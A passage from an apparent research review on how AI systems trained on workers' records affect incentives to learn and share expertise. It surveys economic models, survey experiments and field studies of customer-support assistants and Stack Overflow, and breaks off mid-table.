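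A firm whose workers cannot leave wants human backup for the AI at the lowest cost. It invests most in the least skilled workers, raises them to a target level if it can, and lets the skills of anyone comfortably above that level decline. When workers can leave, the firm has another reason to invest, because workers prefer jobs that teach them skills they can sell later. This second reason favours investing in people just below the AI's level, because their extra skill is worth more in the market and keeping them involved reduces output less.

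Becker's argument suggests that mobility should reduce a firm's investment in general skill. Singh and colleagues prove that it does so when workers respond only weakly to differences in what jobs teach. When workers respond strongly, investment in their model can rise above the level a firm would choose if its workers could not leave. Investment can also come later, or two identical firms can split, with one training people and the other hiring from the shared pool. These outcomes are possible in the model but are not general results, and field evidence on training under noncompete agreements is relevant to how common they are.

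The AI in this model improves without learning from the firm's workers. If engaged workers' corrections also trained it, engagement would benefit the firm in a second way. Some of that benefit would reduce the first, because a firm with captive workers invests less in them as the AI becomes more reliable. A firm with mobile workers invests more in them as the AI becomes more capable, because a more capable AI gives people more to learn from and makes an engaging job more attractive. Capture could therefore lead a firm to offer more training or less, depending on whether it mainly makes the AI fail less often or perform better when it works.

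### Skill as future training data

A worker's skill can also benefit people she never bargains with. Suppose learning costs 120 and adds 100 to her own output and 50 to other people's, because her work improves an AI system that they all use. The skill is worth more than it costs, but she would lose 20 by acquiring it even if she kept all of the 100.

Cai models a whole economy in which each worker decides every year how much of her task to hand to AI. Handing work over builds her expertise a quarter as fast as doing it herself, a figure Cai chose in light of experiments on students and programmers. The AI's quality depends on a shared record of what everybody did in the past, and nobody pays a worker for adding to it. Since the AI's output mostly repeats what the record already contains, heavy AI use adds little new judgement to it. With the model's estimated values, a novice's action puts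 about forty times as much weight on fresh evidence when she does the work herself as when she leaves it to AI. An expert who does the work herself puts about twice as much weight on fresh evidence as a novice who does the same.

Workers who start above a tipping point in expertise do most of the work themselves and become experts, while those who start below it rely on AI, learn slowly and stay below it. If every new worker starts as a beginner, workers eventually give AI 88 per cent of the work on average, mean expertise falls from 25.4 to 16.8 on the model's scale, and the quality of the shared record drops by about half.

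A planner who took the shared record into account would cut AI use to 39 per cent and raise mean expertise to 21.7. In the long run, welfare in the model would be about 12 per cent higher. The gain shrinks to about 0.3 per cent after counting the years in which workers give up output to rebuild their skills, so on these numbers the case for intervening depends heavily on how much weight one gives to later generations. Better technology does not close the gap, because no amount of processing can recover judgements that nobody made. When Cai made the AI twenty times more efficient at processing data, the share of work that people handed to it rose to 99 per cent.

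The argument is strongest for AI that learns from the pooled records of many employers. A single firm that trains AI on its own staff's records owns the system, so it bears the loss when those records become outdated. It would have a reason to keep some people working unaided, much as the firm in Singh and colleagues' model keeps a backup.

### Forces that favour learning

The opening illustration assumed that the copy reduced only the return on the skill. In practice, it could also reduce the cost of learning. If newcomers can study the best agents' methods through the AI system and learn for 15 instead of 30, a return of 20 makes learning worthwhile. The benefit depends on how people use the system. Cai cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT learned less mathematics than a control group, but safeguards that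 stopped it from giving direct answers removed the loss.

Copying part of a worker's judgement can also raise the value of the rest. Suppose the AI handles routine cases and the worker's judgement on the remaining hard ones becomes worth 70 to the firm instead of 40. Her half is then 35, so she learns, even though the employer has copied most of what she used to do. This effect is central to the model by Chequer and colleagues, in which data can replace some of a worker's skills but not others. A firm with enough data can use it in place of the replaceable skills and keep the worker for the rest, or dismiss her and run on data alone. Unemployed workers can pay to retrain in skills that data cannot replace.

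Chequer and colleagues estimated the model from US business surveys linked to tax records. Among firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022, wages grew on average 2 to 3 per cent more for the workers most exposed to it than for their less exposed colleagues, but exposed workers at firms that shed staff fell behind by roughly 6 to 7 per cent. When the researchers simulated a ninefold rise in the exposure of new workers' skills, the retraining rate increased from 17 to 69 per cent, wages rose by about 10 per cent, and unemployment settled at 6.3 per cent instead of 4.5. When they also assumed that data could perfectly replace the other skills, unemployment reached almost 15 per cent.

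These estimates are based on AI that firms adopted before chatbots were common, and Chequer and colleagues caution that the survey may miss the effects of newer systems. Workers in their model also start with randomly drawn skills and retrain only after losing a job, so they never face the newcomer's choice of whether to learn a skill that an employer might later copy. The model does show that capture can redirect learning towards other skills. In a study that tracked only the copied skill, this shift would look like a decline in learning.

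The remaining force depends on who owns the copy. Wu and Sundararajan point to platforms where independent experts create AI twins and use them to serve more clients than they could in person. Suppose the worker in the illustration owned the copy of her skill and licensed it to three other firms for 20 each, on top of the 50 she earns in her job. Her return would be 110, so she would learn even at a cost that would have deterred her before AI existed. Wu and Sundararajan suggest that employees might own a fraction of what they help to train, but warn that the cost of arranging this and the difficulty of attributing contributions could make it unworkable. If licensing is widespread, newcomers have to compete with copies of established experts as well as with the experts themselves.

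### Three causes that look alike

People may learn less after their employer brings in AI, and not necessarily because of capture. They may expect to lose the return on the skill, as in the opening illustration. They may still want the skill but no longer do the tasks that taught it. Or the AI may have acquired the skill without any worker's data, so the skill pays less whatever the employer does with its records. Survey or payroll data could show the same fall in training in all three cases.

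| Cause | If the firm trains on staff records in secret | If the firm binds itself never to train on staff records |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of returns | Newcomers learn as before | Learning recovers |
| Lack of practice | Learning falls | Learning stays low while AI does the practice tasks |
| AI that needs no worker's data | Learning falls once people see that the AI can do the job | Learning stays low |

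Lack of practice can erode skill even when people's returns from it are secure. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After the doctors had routinely used AI assistance, the rate at which they found precancerous growths when working without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. They had no obvious reason to expect the skill to stop paying, and a promise about data would not have helped them.

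*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models the effects of lost practice across generations. Novices accept low pay to learn tacit skills by doing routine tasks alongside experts. When machines take over those tasks, experts gain immediately, but fewer novices learn. In the model, the market automates too much. Ide roughly estimates that automating 5 per cent of entry-level tasks would lower long-run annual growth in US output per person by 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30 per cent would lower it by 0.35. AI assistants that give experts skills they failed to acquire as novices make up for some of the loss, but they also weaken novices' reasons to seek hands-on training. This brings the model closer to those in which capture lowers the returns to skill.

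Automation can also create opportunities to learn. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models a technology that takes over junior tasks and also helps managers devise new ones for juniors to learn from. Where on-the-job learning is powerful enough, the economy can settle into either a high-learning or a low-learning state. Cheaper technology increases learning in the first and pushes it towards zero in the second. Afrouzi and colleagues therefore recommend taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidising, at the same rate, what firms spend on creating tasks, rather than taxing the technology itself.

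Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model AI whose accuracy does not depend on what workers do, so it needs no data from them. Cai describes the mechanism as AI replacing people's own effort to learn. General knowledge is a public good in this model, so each person who stops learning also makes others worse off. According to Afrouzi and colleagues' summary, the economy can reach more than one long-run state, including one in which human learning shuts down, and the remedy works through the AI's accuracy.

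How often AI can acquire a skill without workers' data depends on the task. Cai argues that AI can improve by practising on its own where success is well defined and feedback is frequent, as in formal mathematics and some games. In clinical assessment or legal analysis, feedback comes late and is partly a matter of opinion, so human records matter more. AI can learn more skills on its own as people find ways to check more kinds of work automatically. Code with good tests, for example, meets both conditions, so an employer's promise not to train AI on staff records does less to protect a programmer's return on learning than a lawyer's.

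The causes also occur together. Ide cites a finding by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) that employment among early-career workers fell by about 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. People who are not hired get no practice, and the prospect of not being hired lowers the expected return on studying for the job. Both effects can occur even if no one recorded the older workers.

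### When less learning is efficient

In the opening illustration, the copy could exist only if the worker learned. If the firm already has a copy worth 60, perhaps made from the skill of people who have since retired, a newcomer who learns adds only the other 40. The skill was worth learning at any cost up to 100 before the copy existed, but now only at a cost up to 40. It is therefore efficient for someone who would have to spend 70 to put the effort into something else.

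The newcomer whose cost of learning is 30 should still learn, but she won't, because an equal split gives her only 20, as in the opening case. The total loss from her decision is now 10, because the copy is already in place, compared with 70 when the copy depended on her. Someone who saw only her wage and her decision could not tell the two cases apart.

Once AI has copied a skill, the skill resembles the inventions that Becker contrasted it with. Letting everyone use an existing invention is efficient, but people who expect that have less reason to invent the next one. Whether lower investment in skill is efficient therefore depends on whether the copy will need replacing. It also depends on how often the copy fails. If it fails a tenth of the time and a trained worker then produces the full 100, she adds 46 on average instead of 40, so training is worthwhile at a higher learning cost.

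Decay matters more than failure when one copy serves many posts. Suppose a copy adds 60 at each of ten posts, but this would fall to 30 unless somebody with the skill keeps the copy up to date. The first person to learn the skill adds 40 at her own post and preserves 30 at each of the ten, for a total of 340. The second adds only 40. If learning costs 70, the efficient number of trained people is one, down from ten before the copy existed.

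Even Cai's planner, who counts the value of human work as training data, leaves the least skilled workers fully dependent on AI. They learn so slowly that the losses from rebuilding their skill would outweigh the gains over the rest of a career. The planner focuses on workers in the middle of the skill range, where practice raises skill fastest and improves the shared record most.

Workers do worse when captured data stays useful for longer. When Chequer and colleagues cut the rate at which data becomes obsolete in their model by 90 per cent, the share of fully automated production rose from 17 to 41 per cent and wages fell by 1.5 per cent. This was the only scenario in which wages fell. When data goes out of date quickly, firms keep needing people who can produce more of it.

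Firms may still fail to get the experts they need. In the example with ten posts, a newcomer who expects to receive half of the 40 she adds at her own post will not spend 70 on learning, so nobody learns and the copy fades at all ten posts. To keep one expert, the firm has to pay her for maintaining the copy as well as for her own output, and she has to believe, before she starts to learn, that it will.

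## Experiments on sharing knowledge with AI

In the models, experts withhold knowledge because their employer can later use the AI system against them in bargaining. Experiments can test whether people do this, but they need a baseline for how much people share without AI, because colleagues failed to share knowledge long before the technology existed.

### Sharing between colleagues

*Workplace Knowledge Flows*, by Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, describes a 2017 field experiment at a company whose agents sell television, phone and internet packages to people who call in. The company routes calls to agents at random, so everyone gets the same mix of customers. Even so, an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 70 per cent more revenue per call than one at the 25th. Part of the gap came from technique, such as knowing which products to bundle or what to offer a customer who fails a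 credit check.

The researchers randomly paired more than 650 agents and divided them into four groups according to their sales manager. In the meetings group, partners used a worksheet to discuss their hardest calls of the week and write down each other's advice, and those who filled it in could keep talking over a free lunch. In the incentives group, pairs competed to raise their joint revenue for a prize worth about $50 each. A combined group had both the meetings and the prize, and a control group had partners but no instructions or prize.

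During the four-week experiment, revenue per call rose by 24 per cent in the meetings group and 13 per cent in the incentives group, relative to the controls. The combined group did little better than the meetings group. Twenty weeks later, agents who had held meetings were still selling 15 to 20 per cent more than the controls, while the gain in the incentives group had disappeared. The published version, *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (2020), reports an average gain from meetings of more than 15 per cent. Because that gain outlasted the experiment, it probably came from learning, whereas the prize seems only to have made agents work harder.

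Before the experiment, the main obstacle to getting advice was the awkwardness of asking. Agents knew who the top sellers were, thought they would help if approached, and expected their advice to raise sales by about 12 per cent. Many still did not ask, and one described an "intimidation factor". The top sellers gave advice without being paid for it, although they improved only when their partner was also a strong seller. Commission depended partly on how an agent ranked against her peers, so helping a colleague could reduce an agent's own commission, but one better partner among hundreds of agents makes little difference to anyone's ranking.

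AI capture probably reverses this. An agent who reads a suggested reply on screen avoids the awkwardness of admitting ignorance. But the expert is now teaching a system that can help every agent and remain in use after she leaves, so her willingness to coach a colleague over lunch is weak evidence that she would willingly train a model.

Even when colleagues shared knowledge with each other, most of the extra money went to the firm. In the groups that held meetings, agents earned $27 to $35 more a week, while the firm took in $530 to $700 more in revenue per agent.

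### What workers say they know

In early 2025 Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 full-time US workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A quarter worked in management occupations and 18 per cent in computing or mathematics. Across the sample, 72 per cent said they managed someone. The sample therefore represents office staff better than the call-centre agents whose work AI suppliers have been recording.

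The survey asked workers about expertise that is missing from their employer's manuals and training materials and that the employer might lose if they left. In client interaction, communication, project management and data analysis, more than 80 per cent of workers reported having "some" or "a lot" of such knowledge, and at least 40 per cent reported "a lot". About 60 per cent had work-relevant information in personal emails or chats, and a similar share had some in the prompt history of a personal AI account. Workers may overestimate their value to their employer, so these figures are better evidence of what they think they could withhold than of what a firm would lose.

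Most also believed that their employer monitored them, with 82 per cent saying it tracked productivity, 70 per cent that it monitored communications and 65 per cent that it monitored online and computer activity. Fewer thought it recorded audio (35 per cent) or their screens (26 per cent), which show most directly how someone does a job. Fewer than half had received formal rules on what data the employer could collect or how it could use them.

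Few workers understood the link between those records and AI. Although 86 per cent had tried AI tools at work, only 9.5 per cent answered all three questions about the role of human-made data correctly. Two of the questions asked what would most help to build a customer-service or medical AI, and offered choices such as formal documents, large amounts of poorly labelled data, or examples from expert workers. Most of the sample was therefore close to the model's simplest case, in which people reveal everything because they do not know that what they reveal trains a system.

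### The two videos

Cullen and colleagues then showed each worker one of two animated videos at random, each about two minutes long. Both covered customer-service chats, expense reports and consultants' slide decks, and explained that AI may be able to do some of the viewer's tasks. Only the treatment video added that AI can learn these skills from records of people at work, for example by studying how the best agents handle difficult customers.

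On three new questions about the value of experienced workers' data, people who had watched the treatment video got 1.5 right on average, compared with 1.0 in the control group.

The main outcome was a withholding index. Workers rated their interest in giving a recorded demonstration of their skills, documenting their work in detail and accepting more monitoring. Those with work-relevant personal messages or AI prompts also said whether they would share any. The index is the average share of these items on which a worker was unwilling. The treatment video raised it by 35 per cent.

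That is a rise in the share who were unwilling, which can sound larger than it is. If 15 per cent of people refuse and refusals rise by 35 per cent, about 20 per cent refuse. The share who agree then falls from 85 to 80 per cent, a drop of only about 6 per cent. Cullen and colleagues report that, among workers who had work-relevant personal messages or prompts, willingness to share any of them was about 6 per cent lower in the treatment group.

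Workers also imagined that their employer was monitoring them, and said whether they would change their pace, the quality of their work or their use of official channels. An index of intended "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming or keeping work off the record) was 19 per cent higher in the treatment group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearer effect was therefore on workers' willingness to write things down. This slightly favours the models in which workers can hide what they know without producing less.

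All these answers are statements of intent, given straight after a video on the subject, so some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The two videos also differ in more than one way. The treatment video describes employers recording screens and calls, so viewers might object to being watched even if they did not fear being copied. The treatment also nearly doubled the share who strongly disagreed that paying wages entitles an employer to recordings of how people work, from about 6 to about 11 per cent, which could reflect either reaction.

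Cullen and colleagues reported in a March 2026 seminar abstract that workers believe they have substantial flexibility in how much knowledge they share. This matters because withholding makes sense in the models only when workers lose little by it, though the finding is again about what workers believe.

### Putting a price on one's own data

To get closer to real behaviour, Cullen and colleagues drew on a sample of people who all earned money from surveys, work for which AI models that imitate respondents could compete. The researchers described a venture to build such models, then asked participants whether their answers from that day's survey could be used for AI development. A large majority of both groups agreed. Consent was 3 per cent lower among those who had seen the treatment video, a marginally significant difference. The control group had also just read what the data were for,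 which probably narrowed the gap.

The researchers then asked how much people would charge to take a 100-minute follow-up survey that would help an AI model imitate them. A random half also saw a reminder that the researchers might use other people's data instead if the price was too high.

| | Extra pay demanded by the treatment group | Implied price, control group | Implied price, treatment group |
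|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder of competition | $13 (25 per cent) | about $52 | about $65 |
| Reminder of competition | $4 (10 per cent) | about $40 | about $44 |

Each implied price is the extra amount divided by its percentage. By this calculation, the reminder lowered the treatment group's price by about $21, more than the video had raised it. The $13 difference was not statistically significant, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it matches the three-worker example, where nobody could charge for data that two colleagues would supply anyway.

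According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, a later version of the study, dated March 2026, showed 971 Prolific participants one of two videos. One explained that AI can learn from records of workers' behaviour, including their own survey responses, and the other was equivalent but left this out. The researchers then offered participants a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey data. Among those who were told what AI can learn from, 41 per cent turned it down, against 25 per cent of the control group. They were also less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay.

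With roughly 485 people in each group, a gap of 16 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Measured the same way as the 2025 result, consent fell by about 21 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in 2025. One likely reason is that the 2026 video was about the participants' own survey answers, while the 2025 video was about office work in general.

Turning down $10 for data that already exist means giving up money, so this is the best evidence from these studies that awareness makes people withhold. It is weaker evidence that they withhold to protect their bargaining position. A developer can learn from thousands of other respondents, so one person's refusal hardly changes how good the AI becomes or what that person can earn later. In the model by Cullen and colleagues, someone in that position does best to take the money. People who refused may have misjudged how much their data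 mattered, cared about privacy, or disliked what the AI was for.

Experiments with a bargaining game also suggest that people who train AI care about more than their own pay. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a news article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Payouts ranged from $1 to $6. Players who believed their choices would teach an AI to play were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when that cost them money. These players had no skill to protect, and they seem to have been willing to give up money to set a better example for the AI.

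*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested whether reading about how their data would be used changes how people behave when training AI. Most participants agreed to let their choices in a game train AI, and most chose not to read how the data would be used. Those who agreed without reading played like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation changed behaviour no more than a short one. Participants chose whether to read, so the readers may already have differed from the others. Still, a clause in an employment contract that hardly anyone reads would probably lead workers to withhold far less knowledge than a two-minute video they have to watch.

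### A human or an AI as the recipient

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* compared sharing with AI to sharing with people, which none of the experiments above did. In June and July 2026, the researchers recruited 61 full-time professionals online, from management, sales, human resources and marketing, and paid each $10 for about an hour. Each worked through a realistic case from their own field. In the human-resources case, an employee complained privately about a manager but did not want the complaint filed. In the sales case, a customer demanded a discount above the salesperson's approval limit.

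Participants described how they would handle the case, explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated coworkers, played by a language model. Software then turned this material into about 15 points of know-how and a preview of an agent skill file, which participants could correct. They then decided whether to let an organisation's repository reuse it. The repository would serve other human professionals for a random half of participants and AI systems for the rest.

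In the human group, 30 of 31 people agreed, compared with 23 of 30 in the AI group. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but if one more person in the AI group had agreed, the same test would have given p = 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

That choice was hypothetical, but the researchers also asked participants whether to add their material to a real public repository, and the gap was wider for the real choice.

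| Share of participants who agreed to release | To human professionals | To AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, to an organisation (hypothetical) | 97% | 77% |
| Anything, to the public repository (real) | 90% | 60% |
| Written reasoning, to the public repository | 84% | 43% |
| The solution itself, to the public repository | 77% | 40% |
| Reasons for decisions that the software extracted, to the public repository | 74% | 43% |

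On average, people in the human group released 4.35 of six kinds of material to the public repository, and those in the AI group released 2.60. This gap was larger than in the hypothetical choice, which could be because the choice was real or because it had a wider audience. Among people who agreed to share, the kinds of material they released did not clearly depend on whether the recipient was human or AI, though such a small sample could easily miss a difference.

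Participants' explanations only partly match the economic models. On a seven-point scale, the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them (4.07 against 3.10) and more control over how others would interpret their knowledge (4.70 against 3.94). Five people in the AI group mentioned fear of being replaced, compared with one in the human group. One participant worried about sharing with AI "if it ends up replacing you because you have trained AI". But the two groups gave similar answers on whether sharing would reduce the unique value of their expertise (3.77 in the AI group, 3.90 in the human group), although someone who expects a copy of her expertise to lower her wage should worry about this loss of scarcity.

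Fewer people in the AI group also mentioned helping others as a reason for sharing, eight compared with sixteen in the human group. The AI group may therefore have held back partly because it saw less good in sharing, as well as more danger. Some also doubted that AI had the judgement to use what they gave it, and one thought the extracted skills were fine for simple conversations but not for anything that needed nuance.

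The researchers described the AI recipient only in broad terms, so participants may have pictured anything from a search tool to an agent that acts on its own. The stakes were also modest, since a typical solution was 125 to 140 words long, the case was invented, and no participant's employer was involved. Reluctance to share could be much greater where an employer wants years of know-how about its own customers, or smaller where it expects staff to take part.

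### Payment and anonymity

The size of these gaps probably depends on payment. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, both groups expected payment to make them more willing to share, by similar amounts. Almost everyone in the human group already agreed to share, so payment could raise sharing mainly in the AI group, which might close much of the gap of 20 percentage points. Credit for each reuse and the power to correct or withdraw a contribution appealed significantly more to the AI group.

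The 35 per cent rise in the withholding index might also be smaller if workers were paid, because the survey did not mention extra pay when it asked how interested people were in documenting their work. The $10 offer did not close the gap in willingness between workers who knew about AI training and those who did not, at least for survey data. These experiments did not offer a range of sums, so they leave open how large a payment would close it. In the sales experiment, paying partners for joint results did not produce lasting learning, probably because the prize rewarded higher sales and not teaching.

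Anonymity would probably affect what people share more than it would affect their fear of being replaced. Participants in the skill study were wary of releasing workplace conversations, and several asked that their names or sensitive details be left out. Removing names could ease those worries for both kinds of recipient. It would not reassure someone who feared replacement, since a model can copy her method without her name. It could also keep the AI group from getting the credit it wanted, unless the company kept a private record of who contributed what, as *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* recommends.

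Respondents to the 2025 survey were answering academics, and fewer would admit that they planned to slow down or avoid official channels if their employer could see who gave each answer. In the workplace itself, anonymity should make withholding knowledge easier, because a manager cannot discipline someone for a gap in the records that nobody can trace.

### Choices that workers face every day

In most of these experiments, people chose once whether to share their knowledge. Many workers never get that choice, because the corrections they make to an AI tool during their normal work can become training data, as *Expertise capture in workplace AI* points out. Experiments that let people refuse with one click could therefore overstate how much people withhold at work.

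A single choice also cannot show how people respond after seeing what their employer does with their knowledge. They might relax if nothing bad happens, or withhold much more after the first colleague loses her job.

None of the AI experiments measured whether people put less effort into learning. The sales experiment came closest to a suitable method because it tracked agents' results for 20 weeks after the meetings ended. A similar study of capture could place some newcomers on teams whose employer has made a binding promise not to train AI on their records, place others on teams without that promise, and test months later what each group can do without AI.

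Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers* describes a field experiment at a large consulting firm that began in July 2026 and runs until July 2027. Employees can build AI agents and train them on their own knowledge. A randomly chosen half get recognition, visibility and promotion opportunities for the agents they create. The trial also randomly varies whether the company combines similar agents into one.

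Combining workers' AI agents could help separate two motives, protecting one's knowledge and gaining recognition. If a consultant's agent stands alone, it copies only her, so she can protect herself by withholding knowledge. If the company merges it with similar agents, her colleagues may supply what she withholds, and the model by Cullen and colleagues predicts that she will have less reason to hold back. But someone who contributes mainly for recognition may put in less effort once her work can't be distinguished in a shared agent.

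## Field data from customer support and public websites

The experiments mostly recorded one decision per person, while field data cover months of ordinary behaviour, including what people do after an AI system has learned from them. The most detailed data come from customer support, where companies record each chat's transcript and duration, and often a customer rating. Data from two public websites, Stack Overflow and Unsplash, cover people who share their work for free and can stop at any time.

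### An assistant trained on the best agents' chats

The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied was an early and clear case of capturing workers' judgement. Its supplier trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 further on past customer chats, labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers so that the model would learn things those agents did but could not explain. The supplier then trained the model to favour replies that showed empathy and cited the right technical document. The assistant made no suggestions on topics where it had too few examples.

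The client sells business software to small and medium-sized American companies. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, most of whom were in the Philippines. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

Because agents received the assistant at different times, the researchers could compare how an agent's results changed when she got it with how results changed over the same months among agents without it. After a pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020, the company extended the assistant over the autumn and winter. Each agent needed a three-hour training session before starting, and only two people ran the sessions, so colleagues on the same team often started months apart. In the average team, 5 per cent of agents had the assistant in October 2020 and 70 per cent had it in January 2021. Managers chose who went first and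 might have favoured stronger agents. But the effects on speed were almost identical when the researchers used the date an agent's team first got the assistant instead of her own start date.

| Agents | Change in problems solved per hour | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | Up 15 per cent, from about 2.0 to 2.3 | None of any size |
| Least skilled fifth | Up 36 per cent | Better |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change | Slightly fewer problems solved per chat, slightly less satisfied customers |
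| Under one month in the job | Up by 0.7 | Better |
| Over a year in the job | No change | Slightly worse |

New agents who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones. The similarity between the two groups' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning. These results fit the idea that the assistant passed on the best agents' methods, though changes in what customers asked about could also have affected the wording.

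Software outages sometimes left agents without the assistant for a few minutes or hours, which showed whether they had learned anything themselves. Those who had been using it still finished chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they had it. The gain was small if the outage came one month after an agent started using the assistant and larger if it came after three. It appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

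These estimates are rough. Outages were rare, and the gain during them was larger than the 10 to 15 per cent gain when the software was working, so the chats may not have been comparable. The researchers could measure only how long these chats took, and a shorter chat is not necessarily better.

Even so, the outages are the best field evidence that capture can make learning easier, as in the earlier example of a newcomer who can learn a skill for 15 instead of 30. However, these agents learned things that were already in the company's records. Nobody measured whether they also tried to become better than the agents whose chats had trained the model.

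### What being the best agent pays

The company paid agents an hourly wage plus bonuses for reaching targets, such as a set number of chats per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's take-home pay. The study had no data on individual pay, so the effect on the return to skill has to be inferred from the bonus scheme.

Suppose an agent gets a $300 monthly bonus for solving at least 1.8 problems an hour. A weak agent who solves 1.4 misses the bonus, and a strong agent who solves 2.5 gets it. The assistant then raises the weak agent to 1.9, about the gain that the least skilled fifth made, so both get the bonus. The strong agent has lost nothing, but a newcomer no longer earns more by becoming as good as she is. If the company raises the target to 2.2, only the strong agent gets the bonus. If it raises the target to 2.6, neither does, and the strong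 agent is worse off partly because the assistant used her chats to help the others improve.

Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that the assistant had probably raised bonuses, but that the gains might not last because companies commonly raise targets when too many agents reach them. This is a ratchet effect, but while a pieceworker who fears a rate cut can slow down, a support agent cannot stop the target from rising if the assistant has already spread her methods to hundreds of colleagues.

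There was no sign that top agents left in protest. The assistant cut the quit rate among agents with less than six months in the job by about 10 percentage points, from 25 per cent, and quit rates also fell at every level of skill. These effects could be overestimated if the company gave the assistant first to people it expected to stay.

### Why the best agents' quality fell

The small loss of quality among top agents matters because their chats continue to train the model. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues again report small declines in quality among the most skilled and most experienced agents. They write that the AI's suggestions may distract these agents, or tempt them to send an adequate reply instead of working out a better one. Top agents increased their use of suggestions over time as quickly as everyone else, even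 though they gained little from it. A third possibility is that top agents keep their best methods out of the chats, which would also lead them to solve fewer problems.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has better data on this question. It reports a randomised trial at Taobao, the shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, with 5,940 agents who handle refunds, exchanges and deliveries. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, 2,895 randomly chosen agents had an assistant that Alibaba had trained on service chats and order records. It suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. On average, the assistant raised customers' ratings slightly, by 0.04 on a five-point scale, and made no difference to how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Its effects varied widely between agents.

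| Effect of having the assistant | Lowest-rated fifth of agents | Highest-rated fifth of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average customer rating (out of 5) | Up 0.81 | Down 0.28 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | Down 21.5 points | Up 7 points |
| Customers back within three days | No significant change | Up 0.9 points |
| Share of chats in which agents used a suggestion | 39 per cent | 18 per cent |

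Among agents with the assistant, the gap in ratings between the top and bottom fifths halved in four weeks, from 1.8 points to 0.9. Part of the change came from top agents getting worse.

Ni and colleagues attribute the decline to disrupted work habits. Taobao agents handle between two and three chats at once. When top agents used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer, they took longer to reply, and more customers came back within ten minutes. About half of the agents' switches were to the opening stage of another chat, where the assistant helps most. Top agents did not seem to get different kinds of problems from other agents, or worse suggestions. Some of the estimates, including the one for extra time in other chats, are only marginally significant.

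This explanation fits the data better than withholding does, since an agent trying to hide her methods would have no particular reason to spend longer in other chats. But the trial covered only agents with less than a year in the job, who averaged about four months. Its top fifth were therefore quick learners, and experts with ten years of know-how to protect might behave differently.

Neither study was designed to detect withholding. Both compare agents who had an assistant with agents who did not, and the companies recorded the chats of both groups. Agents without the assistant had nearly as much reason to keep a good method out of the transcript as agents with it. If every top agent had started withholding methods, results would have fallen in both groups and the comparison would have shown no effect from withholding. To detect it, researchers need to compare people who differ in whether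 their work trains the AI, or in whether they know that it does.

The studies also do not measure what happens to effort and learning later. The Taobao trial ended when Alibaba gave the assistant to every agent on 20 February 2024, which left no comparison group. At the software company, agents who received the assistant later, and so probably used a more recent version, gained as much in their first month as earlier ones had. The system therefore did not get worse during the study, but that was only a few months, and the product was stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if top agents contribute fewer original answers, later versions may be less able to solve new problems. They suggest that companies may need to pay workers for the training data they produce. They had no data on whom the company hired afterwards, so they could not tell whether people with less skill, or less interest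 in acquiring it, began to take the job.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions without pay. AI developers have used the site heavily as training data. Meta's LLaMA, one of the last major models whose makers disclosed their training data, was trained partly on Stack Overflow and its sister sites. Contributors therefore had good reason to think they were helping to train systems that could do their work.

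*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) measures how posting on Stack Overflow changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Weekly posts had already been falling by about 7,000 a year, but in the six months after the release they fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. To separate ChatGPT's effect from other influences, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users could not officially get ChatGPT. The other two covered university and research mathematics, at which ChatGPT was then poor. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16 per cent on average relative to those sites, and by about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023.

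This drop could mean that contributors stopped posting to avoid training AI, or that people no longer needed human answers. Most of the evidence supports lower demand. The number of questions alone fell by an estimated 12 per cent, although this figure is less certain. An expert who resents AI might stop answering, but a programmer with a broken program who stops asking has probably found help elsewhere. The fall was also largest for the most widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most training examples. Activity on the Russian site held up better, even though its posts were also public and its contributors had as much reason to mind being copied. The main difference was that ChatGPT was harder for them to use.

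More recent data support this. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed over two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and used an AI system to sort a random sample of 54,600, mostly on Python, by difficulty.

| Level of question | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years later |
|---|---|---|
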